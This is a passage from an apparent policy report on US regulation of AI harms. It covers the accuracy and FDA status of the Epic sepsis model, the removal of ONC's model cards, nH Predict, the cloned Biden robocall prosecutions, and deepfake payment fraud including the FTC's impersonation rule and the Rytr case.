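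Epic also denied that the model was secret. It said hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could find accuracy figures on its website for users. This helped hospitals that had the staff to study the formula and figures, but regulators and outside researchers did not have this access.

Epic's best argument was that patients did better after hospitals began using the model. It pointed to Prisma Health in South Carolina, where sepsis deaths fell after the model came into use, and Epic (2021) publicized a study that linked its warning system to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. An alert can help even if it ranks patients poorly, because it makes someone look at the patient again. However, hospitals often change other parts of their sepsis care when they introduce an alert, so a drop in deaths afterward does not show how much the model contributed.

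Later studies of the original model mostly supported the Michigan team's findings. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments in Texas, where only 7.6% of alerts were correct. A nine-hospital study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

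Another Michigan team tested whether the model's scores merely reflected doctors' existing suspicions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes their study of 77,000 hospitalized adults. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. With only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. Before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, close to chance. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so the model was least accurate before they suspected one, when a warning would have been most useful.

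### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and a hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

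False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff looking for sepsis in the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. At Michigan the model had no usable score for 30% of the sepsis patients, because they fell ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

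The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could get very different results. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

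### The exemption for software that advises doctors

A sepsis alert seems to fit the legal definition of a medical device. But in December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. Software that fails any of them can still be a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets each criterion.

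Under **Criterion 1**, the software must not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body. A single lab result in the patient's record is acceptable, but a continuous stream of glucose readings is a "pattern". A sepsis model that uses lab values and occasional blood pressure readings could pass, but one that takes in a continuous feed from a bedside monitor probably fails. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between occasional and continuous readings.

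**Criterion 2** requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines. Age, symptoms and test results all qualify, so a sepsis model easily meets this criterion.

Under the third criterion, the software must support or advise a health care professional, not a patient. Epic's alerts go to doctors and nurses. The FDA adds that the software must not give a "specific" diagnostic or treatment output, or replace the professional's judgment. A list of possible diagnoses would meet the criterion, but a score for one named disease is harder to classify.

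**Criterion 4** requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its advice, so that he or she does not rely mainly on it. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in clinical studies. Epic's offer to show administrators the formula does not settle whether its model meets this criterion, which concerns the nurse or doctor who receives the alert.

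The last criterion is the hardest to meet because sepsis is urgent. According to the FDA, software for a "critical, time-sensitive" decision fails it because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The Epic model is meant to prompt treatment within hours, so it appears to be a device under the FDA's current interpretation.

### What the FDA's guidance changed

Before that reading, between 2016 and 2022, developers had to judge for themselves whether their software was exempt, and those that decided it was did not have to ask the FDA. Epic released its original model during those years.

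The FDA's final guidance of September 2022 read the exemption narrowly. Software failed criterion 3 if it supported urgent decisions or gave a risk score for a specific disease, so the agency considered sepsis alerts to be devices. But guidance is not binding, so it did not by itself take any product out of use. To enforce its view, the FDA would have had to act against a particular company and be ready to defend its reading in court. The original model was still in use three years later, which suggests that the guidance had limited practical effect on software already in hospitals.

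The FDA can review a sepsis tool as a medical device, as it did when it authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024. Hospitals could then choose between a sepsis tool the FDA had reviewed and an unreviewed one that came with their records software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers some risk scores that the 2022 guidance had treated as devices.

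The revision makes less difference to sepsis alerts. The FDA still objects to urgent software, but now under criterion 4 instead of criterion 3. CITI Program, which trains medical researchers, lists urgent sepsis alerts among the functions that the 2026 guidance treats as devices. In the FDA's own examples, software that uses a patient's blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts to predict future heart trouble falls under the new leniency, but software that uses the same facts to predict trouble in the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA has not fundamentally changed its approach.

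The new position is probably easier to defend, because criterion 4 at least concerns whether a professional can review the advice, while criterion 3 contains nothing about urgency. But the statute sets no time limit, and after *Loper Bright* a court might accept a developer's argument that a nurse can read the five main reasons for an alert in a minute.

The Cures Act also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under FDA control. The Secretary must give notice, allow time for comment, and issue an order finding that a software function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". That finding requires evidence of likely harm, which is difficult to gather when the software's makers do not have to report to the FDA.

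### The transparency rule and its removal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of the health department, certifies electronic records software and came closer to regulating Epic's model directly. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so a large supplier can hardly do without certification.

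From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as "source attributes". They included who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. People in the industry called this set of facts a "model card", a kind of label for AI. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes, publish information about how they did so.

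A model card would have helped a hospital considering the Epic model in 2018. It could have shown that the training data used billing codes and that nobody outside the company had validated the results. It would not have included the AUC of 0.63, which nobody had measured yet. The rule required developers to disclose what they knew but not to commission an independent test.

ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025 and finalized the change on October 26, 2026. The final rule removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed removing. But it still eliminated the model cards and the duty to manage risks, effective December 28, 2026.

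According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC was probably right about clinicians, since few people read documentation during a shift. But most of the public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

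The argument that other regulators will handle safety is weaker. The Cures Act exempts many decision tools from the FDA's authority. The discrimination rule applies to tools that treat groups of patients unfairly, so a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group might not violate it. ONC has removed the federal disclosure rule that applied most directly to such a tool and has put nothing comparable in its place.

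### What hospitals, Medicare and the FDA could do

The table compares the bodies that had some power over the Epic model or its use.

| Body | What it could see | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital using the model | The scores, the formula and its own patients' outcomes | A new threshold, fewer alerts, or an end to its own use |
| Medicare | Bills and hospitals' reports on sepsis care | Changes by hospitals, as a condition of payment |
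| ONC, under the 2025 rule | The developer's disclosures | Corrections, or loss of certification |
| The FDA, if the model is a device | Test data, injury reports and the company's records | Review before sale, or removal from the market |

Hospitals had the best information about the model. The Michigan researchers could test it because they had both its scores and the patients' records. But a hospital can fix a problem only for itself, and many have no data scientists to look for problems. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to support data scientists the way they support the clinicians who adapt national treatment guidelines. After December 28, a hospital that wants the information in a model card will have to ask for it in its contract.

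Medicare had more influence over hospitals than over Epic. It pays for much of sepsis patients' care and judges hospitals partly on how they treat sepsis. That gives hospitals a reason to buy a sepsis alert, whether or not it is accurate. Medicare bills show that a patient had sepsis, but not whether the software failed to flag the case.

The FDA had the strongest powers, but it could use them only if the model was a device. Even then, the reports of deaths and injuries it usually relies on would work poorly, because the doctor of a patient who died after a missed diagnosis might not know that the software should have raised an alert. The first public warning came from academics at one of Epic's customers. Patients were at risk of late treatment, and staff had to deal with false alarms. The 2021 study did not measure how many people were harmed.

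### Pieces Technologies and Texas consumer law

In September 2024 Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, without having to decide whether its product was a medical device. The product used generative AI to summarize patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time.

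Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, violating the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. As in a deception case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the state did not have to show that a false summary had harmed a patient.

The settlement required no payment. Pieces agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or to have an independent auditor support the figure. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate, and no court ruled on the dispute.

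These terms resemble parts of ONC's model card, but they bind only one company, for five years. Consumer law also depends on what the seller has said, so a developer that publishes no accuracy figures gives an attorney general less to challenge, even if its product is worse. In Epic's case, a state would have had to show that figures based on billing codes were likely to mislead hospitals. Epic could have answered that it had told hospitals how it measured accuracy.

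### nH Predict and Medicare Advantage

The dispute over nH Predict concerns an insurer's decision to stop paying for care. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, often in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with past cases. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Device law is largely irrelevant to nH Predict because the tool informs coverage decisions.

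In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and cut off care that patients still needed. One family had paid for months of nursing home care itself. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need.

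The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The 90% figure therefore does not show how often the tool is wrong overall, though it suggests that many patients who did not appeal might have won.

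Medicare has clear authority here because it pays the insurers and sets the terms. Under rules that took effect in January 2024, a Medicare Advantage plan must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long care will last but cannot end coverage based on that prediction alone. Patients can also ask for a fast independent review before their coverage ends. The 2024 rules came after the denials described in the lawsuit.

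In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without the court having to reinterpret Medicare's rules. The families could then seek evidence about how the company used nH Predict. The judge did not find that the tool was inaccurate or had replaced doctors.

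CMS can see much more when it hires the AI companies itself. In 2026 it began a six-state trial called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. According to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies within three months, over problems such as late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. CMS had not told the public about the demands. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

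## The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The message told Democrats to "save" their vote for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. Biden had not recorded the message, and voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

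The cloned Biden voice made national news within a day, while hospitals used the Epic sepsis model for years before outsiders tested it. Finding a law that covered the fake was harder, because no federal agency had clear power to punish someone for faking a politician's voice. The authorities mostly used laws about telephones instead.

### From script to phone call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the calls. One of his clients was Representative Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer admitted that he had acted without Phillips's knowledge.

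The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer. On Friday he asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to place about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician. The magician generated the voice with AI software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

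Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to answer, and he found one in the public filings of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who helped run the write-in campaign. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

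Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life handed the calls to carriers, including Lingo Telecom, that put them on the public phone network. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, about an hour after the planned start, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

The number of people who received the calls is less certain. Kramer told investigators that he had targeted 5,000 registered Democrats. Lingo first produced records of 3,978 calls. Shortly before the FCC proposed to fine it, Lingo reported 13,235 calls, more than Voice Broadcasting was supposed to have placed through all carriers. The FCC had no time to check the higher figure and did not use it.

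### How investigators found Kramer

At about 6:17 p.m., while the robocalls were still going out, a man called Sullivan to ask about the political call he had just received from her number. She dismissed it. By about 8 p.m., ten more strangers had called. She called one of them back and learned about the Biden message. On Monday morning, she reported it to the state attorney general's office as an attempt at voter suppression.

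A "spoofed" call displays a false number, but it can still be traced because each carrier records which company handed it the call. Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace one. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that works under a 2019 federal law, follows these records backward from carrier to carrier. By January 31 it had traced calls to Lingo, which identified Life as its customer. In its answer to an FCC subpoena, dated February 7, Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. The magician did not tell his story to the press until February 23, and Kramer publicly took responsibility three days later.

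On February 6 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other US carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not fix the problem within 48 hours. The same day, New Hampshire's attorney general and a robocall task force of 51 attorneys general sent their own demands to Life.

### The ruling on AI voices

On February 8 the FCC unanimously ruled that "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers current AI technology that generates human voices. The ruling applies whether or not the voice imitates a real person, and AI voices remain legal in calls made with consent.

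The Biden message was a recording, so the 1991 law already covered it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that generate their replies during a live conversation. Without the ruling, a caller using such a system might argue that the law does not apply because no recording is played.

A court could still disagree with the FCC, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025 that federal trial judges do not have to follow the agency's interpretations of the 1991 law. Courts will probably accept the FCC's interpretation of "artificial" anyway, since a voice produced by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

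For political calls, the consent requirement covers cellphones but not ordinary landlines, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*.

### Why the caller ID mattered more than the voice

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which does not mention voices. The law prohibits anyone from knowingly causing a phone to display misleading or inaccurate caller information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The FCC acknowledged that a violation does not depend on what the caller says. It used the cloned voice and the false advice about voting as evidence of Kramer's intent.

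The false number was easy to prove because Kramer had told Voice Broadcasting in writing to use it, and he told investigators that he picked Sullivan deliberately. The law also avoids most of the constitutional trouble that a ban on political lies would cause. The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech, and a government that punishes false campaign statements has to decide which ones are false, which is much harder than deciding whether a call came from Sullivan's phone.

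The fine depended on Kramer's decision to use a number that wasn't his. If he had played the same recording from his own number, the FCC would have had no caller ID case, though it could still have used the consent rules for calls to cellphones.

To calculate the fine, FCC staff checked 3,000 of the calls. They started with the agency's usual $1,000 per call and doubled it because the violation was intentional, egregious and harmful. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call. Kramer did not contest the fine, but he has refused to pay it, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

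Kramer has had less reason to pay since June 4, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court upheld the FCC's system of fines because the fines are not binding. If someone refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case again before a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. Until then, the fine accrues no interest and ignoring it carries no penalty. The department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer and does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

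### What Lingo vouched for

The case against Lingo also concerned the phone number. US carriers must attach a digital signature to calls that start on their internet-based networks, under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN. The signature carries one of three grades:

- A means that the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the displayed number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number.
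- C means that it has no relationship with whoever started the call.

Lingo gave the top grade, an A, to every call from Life. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes two inconsistent explanations from the company. In February, Lingo blamed a switch that had "inadvertently" signed the calls with an A. In March, it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had checked a box promising to identify its own customers and verify their numbers.

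An A is supposed to mean that the carrier has verified the number, and a form from 2021 could not show that anyone had a right to use a number Kramer picked in 2024. Lingo did have an argument, because the technical standard lists a "business agreement" among the ways a carrier can establish that a customer may use a number. The company also told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that it had followed all federal rules and industry standards. The FCC said the false grade made the carriers delivering the calls less likely to block them or mark them as suspicious. It is less clear whether a correct B would have stopped many of them.

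The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, and the company settled for $1 million in August 2024. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Lingo must now check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records. It may give an A-level attestation only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself assigned to the caller, which would have ruled out Sullivan's number.

### The acquittal

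New Hampshire more directly targeted the attempt to keep people from voting. In May 2024 the attorney general announced felony charges of voter suppression and misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate against Kramer, who faced decades in prison.

At his trial in June 2025, Kramer admitted organizing the calls. He testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI and called the stunt "my one good deed this year". The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place at the front of the primary calendar, and the state held its primary early in defiance. Kramer's legal defense was that this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law did not apply.

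A Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges, New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is unclear which argument persuaded this one. One weakness of the straw poll argument was that the party later seated the state's delegates at its national convention. The impersonation charges were also open to challenge, because Biden had not put his name on the ballot and won as a write-in.

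### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo and Life, and later added Voice Broadcasting. Three of their four claims depended on the use of a telephone. These were brought under the 1991 robocall law and two New Hampshire laws, which require recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and forbid misrepresenting where a political call comes from. The fourth was brought under the federal Voting Rights Act, which forbids attempts to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" voters, whether or not a telephone is used.

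The companies settled. Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to a plan to prevent similar calls, and the League dropped its claims against Lingo. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and required only that the allegations were more likely true than not (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025).

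Each of the three voters won $7,500. The court started with $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the two state laws, then tripled the total because it found, relying on the FCC's findings, that Kramer had acted knowingly. It also barred Kramer from deceptive election robocalls anywhere in the country. The voters did not have to show that the call had fooled them, and all three had recognized it as a fake and voted anyway.

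The decision settled less than the League suggested when it called it a "critical precedent". Kramer did not appear, so the court treated the factual allegations against him as true. He never argued, for instance, that some calls had gone to landlines and needed no consent. Federal courts also disagree on whether private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, and the magistrate judge assumed that they can without deciding the question. An earlier ruling in March 2025 carries more weight because Life and Voice Broadcasting had contested the case. In that ruling, the court held that the call could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

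### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had only a narrow statute on impersonation. It bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently pretending to speak for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate, and it bars anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate to raise money. Kramer was not raising money, and if the Phillips campaign did not know about the calls, he was probably not acting as its agent.

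The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC in 2023 to write a rule on deepfakes. In September 2024 the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies to any technology, including AI. The decision is easy to defend legally, because a rule could not have extended the statute to people Congress left out. But it did not address a consultant acting on his own.

### If Kramer had posted the audio online

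If Kramer had posted the same recording on social media, the FCC would have had no case against him or anyone else, because there would have been no call and no caller ID. The two New Hampshire laws in the League's suit would not have applied either. The FTC would have had little basis for acting, because Kramer was not selling anything to voters. Section 230 would probably have protected the platform.

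The remaining options would have been the state's criminal case, which failed, and the Voting Rights Act, which may or may not allow private lawsuits. Federal prosecutors have also tried a conspiracy charge, against Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their rights, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Kramer said that neither the magician nor the calling company knew what he was doing, so a conspiracy charge would have been difficult in his case too.

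Investigators also could not have used the traceback system. They could have demanded account records from the platform, but a careful user can open an account without giving a real name, and copies spread from one account to another.

### Who was held responsible

| Case | Main legal ground | Result | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine | None known |
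| FCC against Lingo | False A grade for the number | $1 million and a compliance plan | $1 million |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Acquittal | None |
| League and voters against Kramer | Voting rights, robocall and state election laws | $22,500 and a nationwide ban | None known |

Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said in September 2024 that Lingo had paid the $1 million. In late 2025 Kramer said he would not pay the voters. Lingo, which carried the calls, therefore appears to be the only party that has paid a penalty, although Kramer wrote the script, chose the number and ordered the calls.

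Neither the magician nor ElevenLabs was a defendant in any of these cases. The magician became a witness, and Kramer said the man had not known how the recording would be used. The robocall and caller ID laws apply to people who make calls or cause them to be made, so they are hard to apply to the developer of a voice-cloning tool. However, the FTC has considered holding toolmakers responsible for impersonation fraud.

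### Overlap or luck

There is a good case that overlapping authority worked. The FCC, the state, the task force and the Justice Department coordinated their investigation, and the FCC and New Hampshire interviewed Kramer together. Forty-nine state attorneys general had already signed memoranda of understanding with the FCC on robocalls. An authority relying only on the voter suppression law would have ended up with nothing when the criminal case failed, but the FCC's fine still stood, and the voters could use the FCC's findings in their own lawsuit.

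However, Kramer made the investigators' job easy. He used American companies, left a trail of emails, and displayed the number of Sullivan, a political insider who knew whom to contact. He told investigators he had chosen her because he expected her to publicize the calls. No authority stopped any of the calls. The last one went out more than 12 hours before Sullivan's report, and the traceback results came eight days after the primary.

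Luck mattered less in finding Kramer than in having a law to use against him. The traceback produced his name before anyone confessed, and it would also have worked on a caller who said less, provided he used American carriers. But the FCC could use its strongest powers only because Kramer used the telephone and displayed a false number.

### The rules in late 2026

In 2024 the FCC proposed two further rules. One, described in the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, would have made callers disclose that a call was AI-generated. The other would have required disclosure of AI content in political ads on television and radio. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, objected that the second rule would intrude on his agency's jurisdiction. The FCC had not finalized either rule when Trump won the 2024 election, and it has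 since moved toward looser regulation.

It remains active against robocalls in general. On November 19, 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers, partly to prevent scam calls, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

Many states now have laws on election deepfakes, some of which cover online posts, but the legal position of these laws is uncertain. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated the First Amendment. Trump has also pushed to stop states from regulating AI, and 36 attorneys general, including New Hampshire's, opposed the idea in a letter to Congress.

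The consent rule for AI voices may get an exception. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, in noncommercial political calls to cellphones without consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned of "a huge opportunity for abuse" close to an election. The FCC (2026) took comments until October 19, and it is unclear whether it ruled before the November 3 vote. Under such an exception, a consultant who displayed his real number could send a cloned voice to thousands of cellphones without breaking either of the FCC's main robocall laws. State election laws and the Voting Rights Act would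 still apply.

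## Deepfake payment fraud and who bears the loss

In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup sent about $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. They were deepfakes, realistic video and audio that the fraudsters had made with AI.

People who commit deepfake payment fraud are hard to find and have usually moved the money before anyone looks for it, so the law mostly decides which of the remaining parties takes the loss. In the United States, that depends on who sent the payment, how they sent it, and whether the account belonged to a person or a company. The use of a deepfake makes little difference.

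### The fraud on Arup

In mid-January, the finance employee received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but the video meeting reassured him. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the meeting in advance from existing footage of the executives. The fake executives gave him instructions but hardly conversed with him.

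The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, an average of about US$1.7 million each. He learned of the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. All the money was gone by the time police received a report on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

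The police described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Arup said the fraud had not affected its financial stability and that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The investigation was still open then. Arup has not published how much it recovered, if anything, so its final loss is unknown.

The case fell outside US jurisdiction because the company was British, and the employee and the receiving accounts were in Hong Kong. But the method would work equally well on an American company.

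### The payment chain in the United States

Suppose the employee worked for an engineering firm in Chicago and the money went to accounts at other US banks. Different authorities would be responsible for each step.

| Step | Main authorities | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool that made the deepfake | FTC, state attorneys general | Bans on unfair or deceptive practices |
| Meeting platform or phone line | FTC for platforms, FCC for calls | The same bans, robocall and caller ID laws |
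| Sending bank | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for personal accounts, courts for company wires | Regulation E, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code |
| Receiving account | Treasury Department, bank supervisors | Anti-money-laundering law |
| Victim's report of the crime | FBI, Justice Department | Federal wire fraud law |

No authority in the table is responsible for the whole payment. The FTC, which has the broadest power over deception, cannot act against banks.

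### The impersonation rule

The fraudsters themselves would have broken an FTC rule by posing as a chief financial officer. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), in force since April 1, 2024, bans posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents. The rule adds little to what Section 5 already prohibits, but it lets the FTC ask a court for penalties and refunds the first time someone breaks it.

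The FTC has won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, Newsroom America reported in October 2026. Consumers reported losing $2.95 billion to imposters in 2024 alone, according to the FTC. The agency can collect only from people it can identify and whose money it can reach.

That problem led the FTC to consider the companies that supply fraudsters. When it published the final rule on March 1, 2024, it also proposed two additions. The first would have banned the impersonation of individuals. The second would have applied to anyone who provided goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer would use them for illegal impersonation. Legal Dive noted that the second addition could affect AI companies and payment platforms.

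Technology groups opposed the supplier clause. In comments summarized in the notice on GovInfo, the Consumer Technology Association questioned whether companies would have to police how customers used their products, and whether that would discourage new products. TechFreedom, a think tank, raised Section 230 and objected to holding a company liable for what it merely had reason to know. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the clause but supported the ban on impersonating individuals.

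In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier clause "at this time". A hearing the next month dealt only with the proposal to cover impersonation of individuals. The FTC does not appear to have adopted that proposal either, since the rule's title still mentioned only government and businesses in September 2026. A caller who clones a grandson's voice and asks for bail money is probably outside the rule, unless he also poses as someone like a police officer. Section 5 still prohibits the deception, but with weaker remedies.

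### The Rytr case

The FTC tested the liability of toolmakers in a case against Rytr, which sold a generative AI service that drafted many kinds of text, including customer reviews. The FTC brought the complaint in September 2024 as one of five cases in a campaign it called "Operation AI Comply", according to the law firm Reed Smith.

Rytr users could type a few words and get a detailed review. The FTC alleged that these reviews often included specific claims unrelated to the user's input, which would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, though Rytr did not post any itself.

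The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Under this old theory, a supplier can violate Section 5 through its customers' deception. The FTC also called Rytr's review service unfair, arguing that it was likely to flood the market with false reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled without admitting liability (Parker Poe, 2025). The settlement, which the commissioners approved on December 16, 2024, over two dissents, banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews.

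Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, argued that the FTC had punished a company because someone might misuse its product. By that reasoning, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would also be liable, since people can use these to produce false advertising. He warned that the approach could strangle "a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. Rytr agreed to the cancellation but had not petitioned for it, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* describes such a step as extremely rare.

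The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* did not abolish supplier liability. It listed three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted it:

- the supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers pass on to consumers;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The FTC found that Rytr fit none of them. Its software could produce an honest first draft, so it was not inherently deceptive. The complaint also never alleged that Rytr knew of customers who were deceiving people, or that anyone had published one of the reviews. The FTC rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had not shown that injury was likely or weighed it against the benefits.

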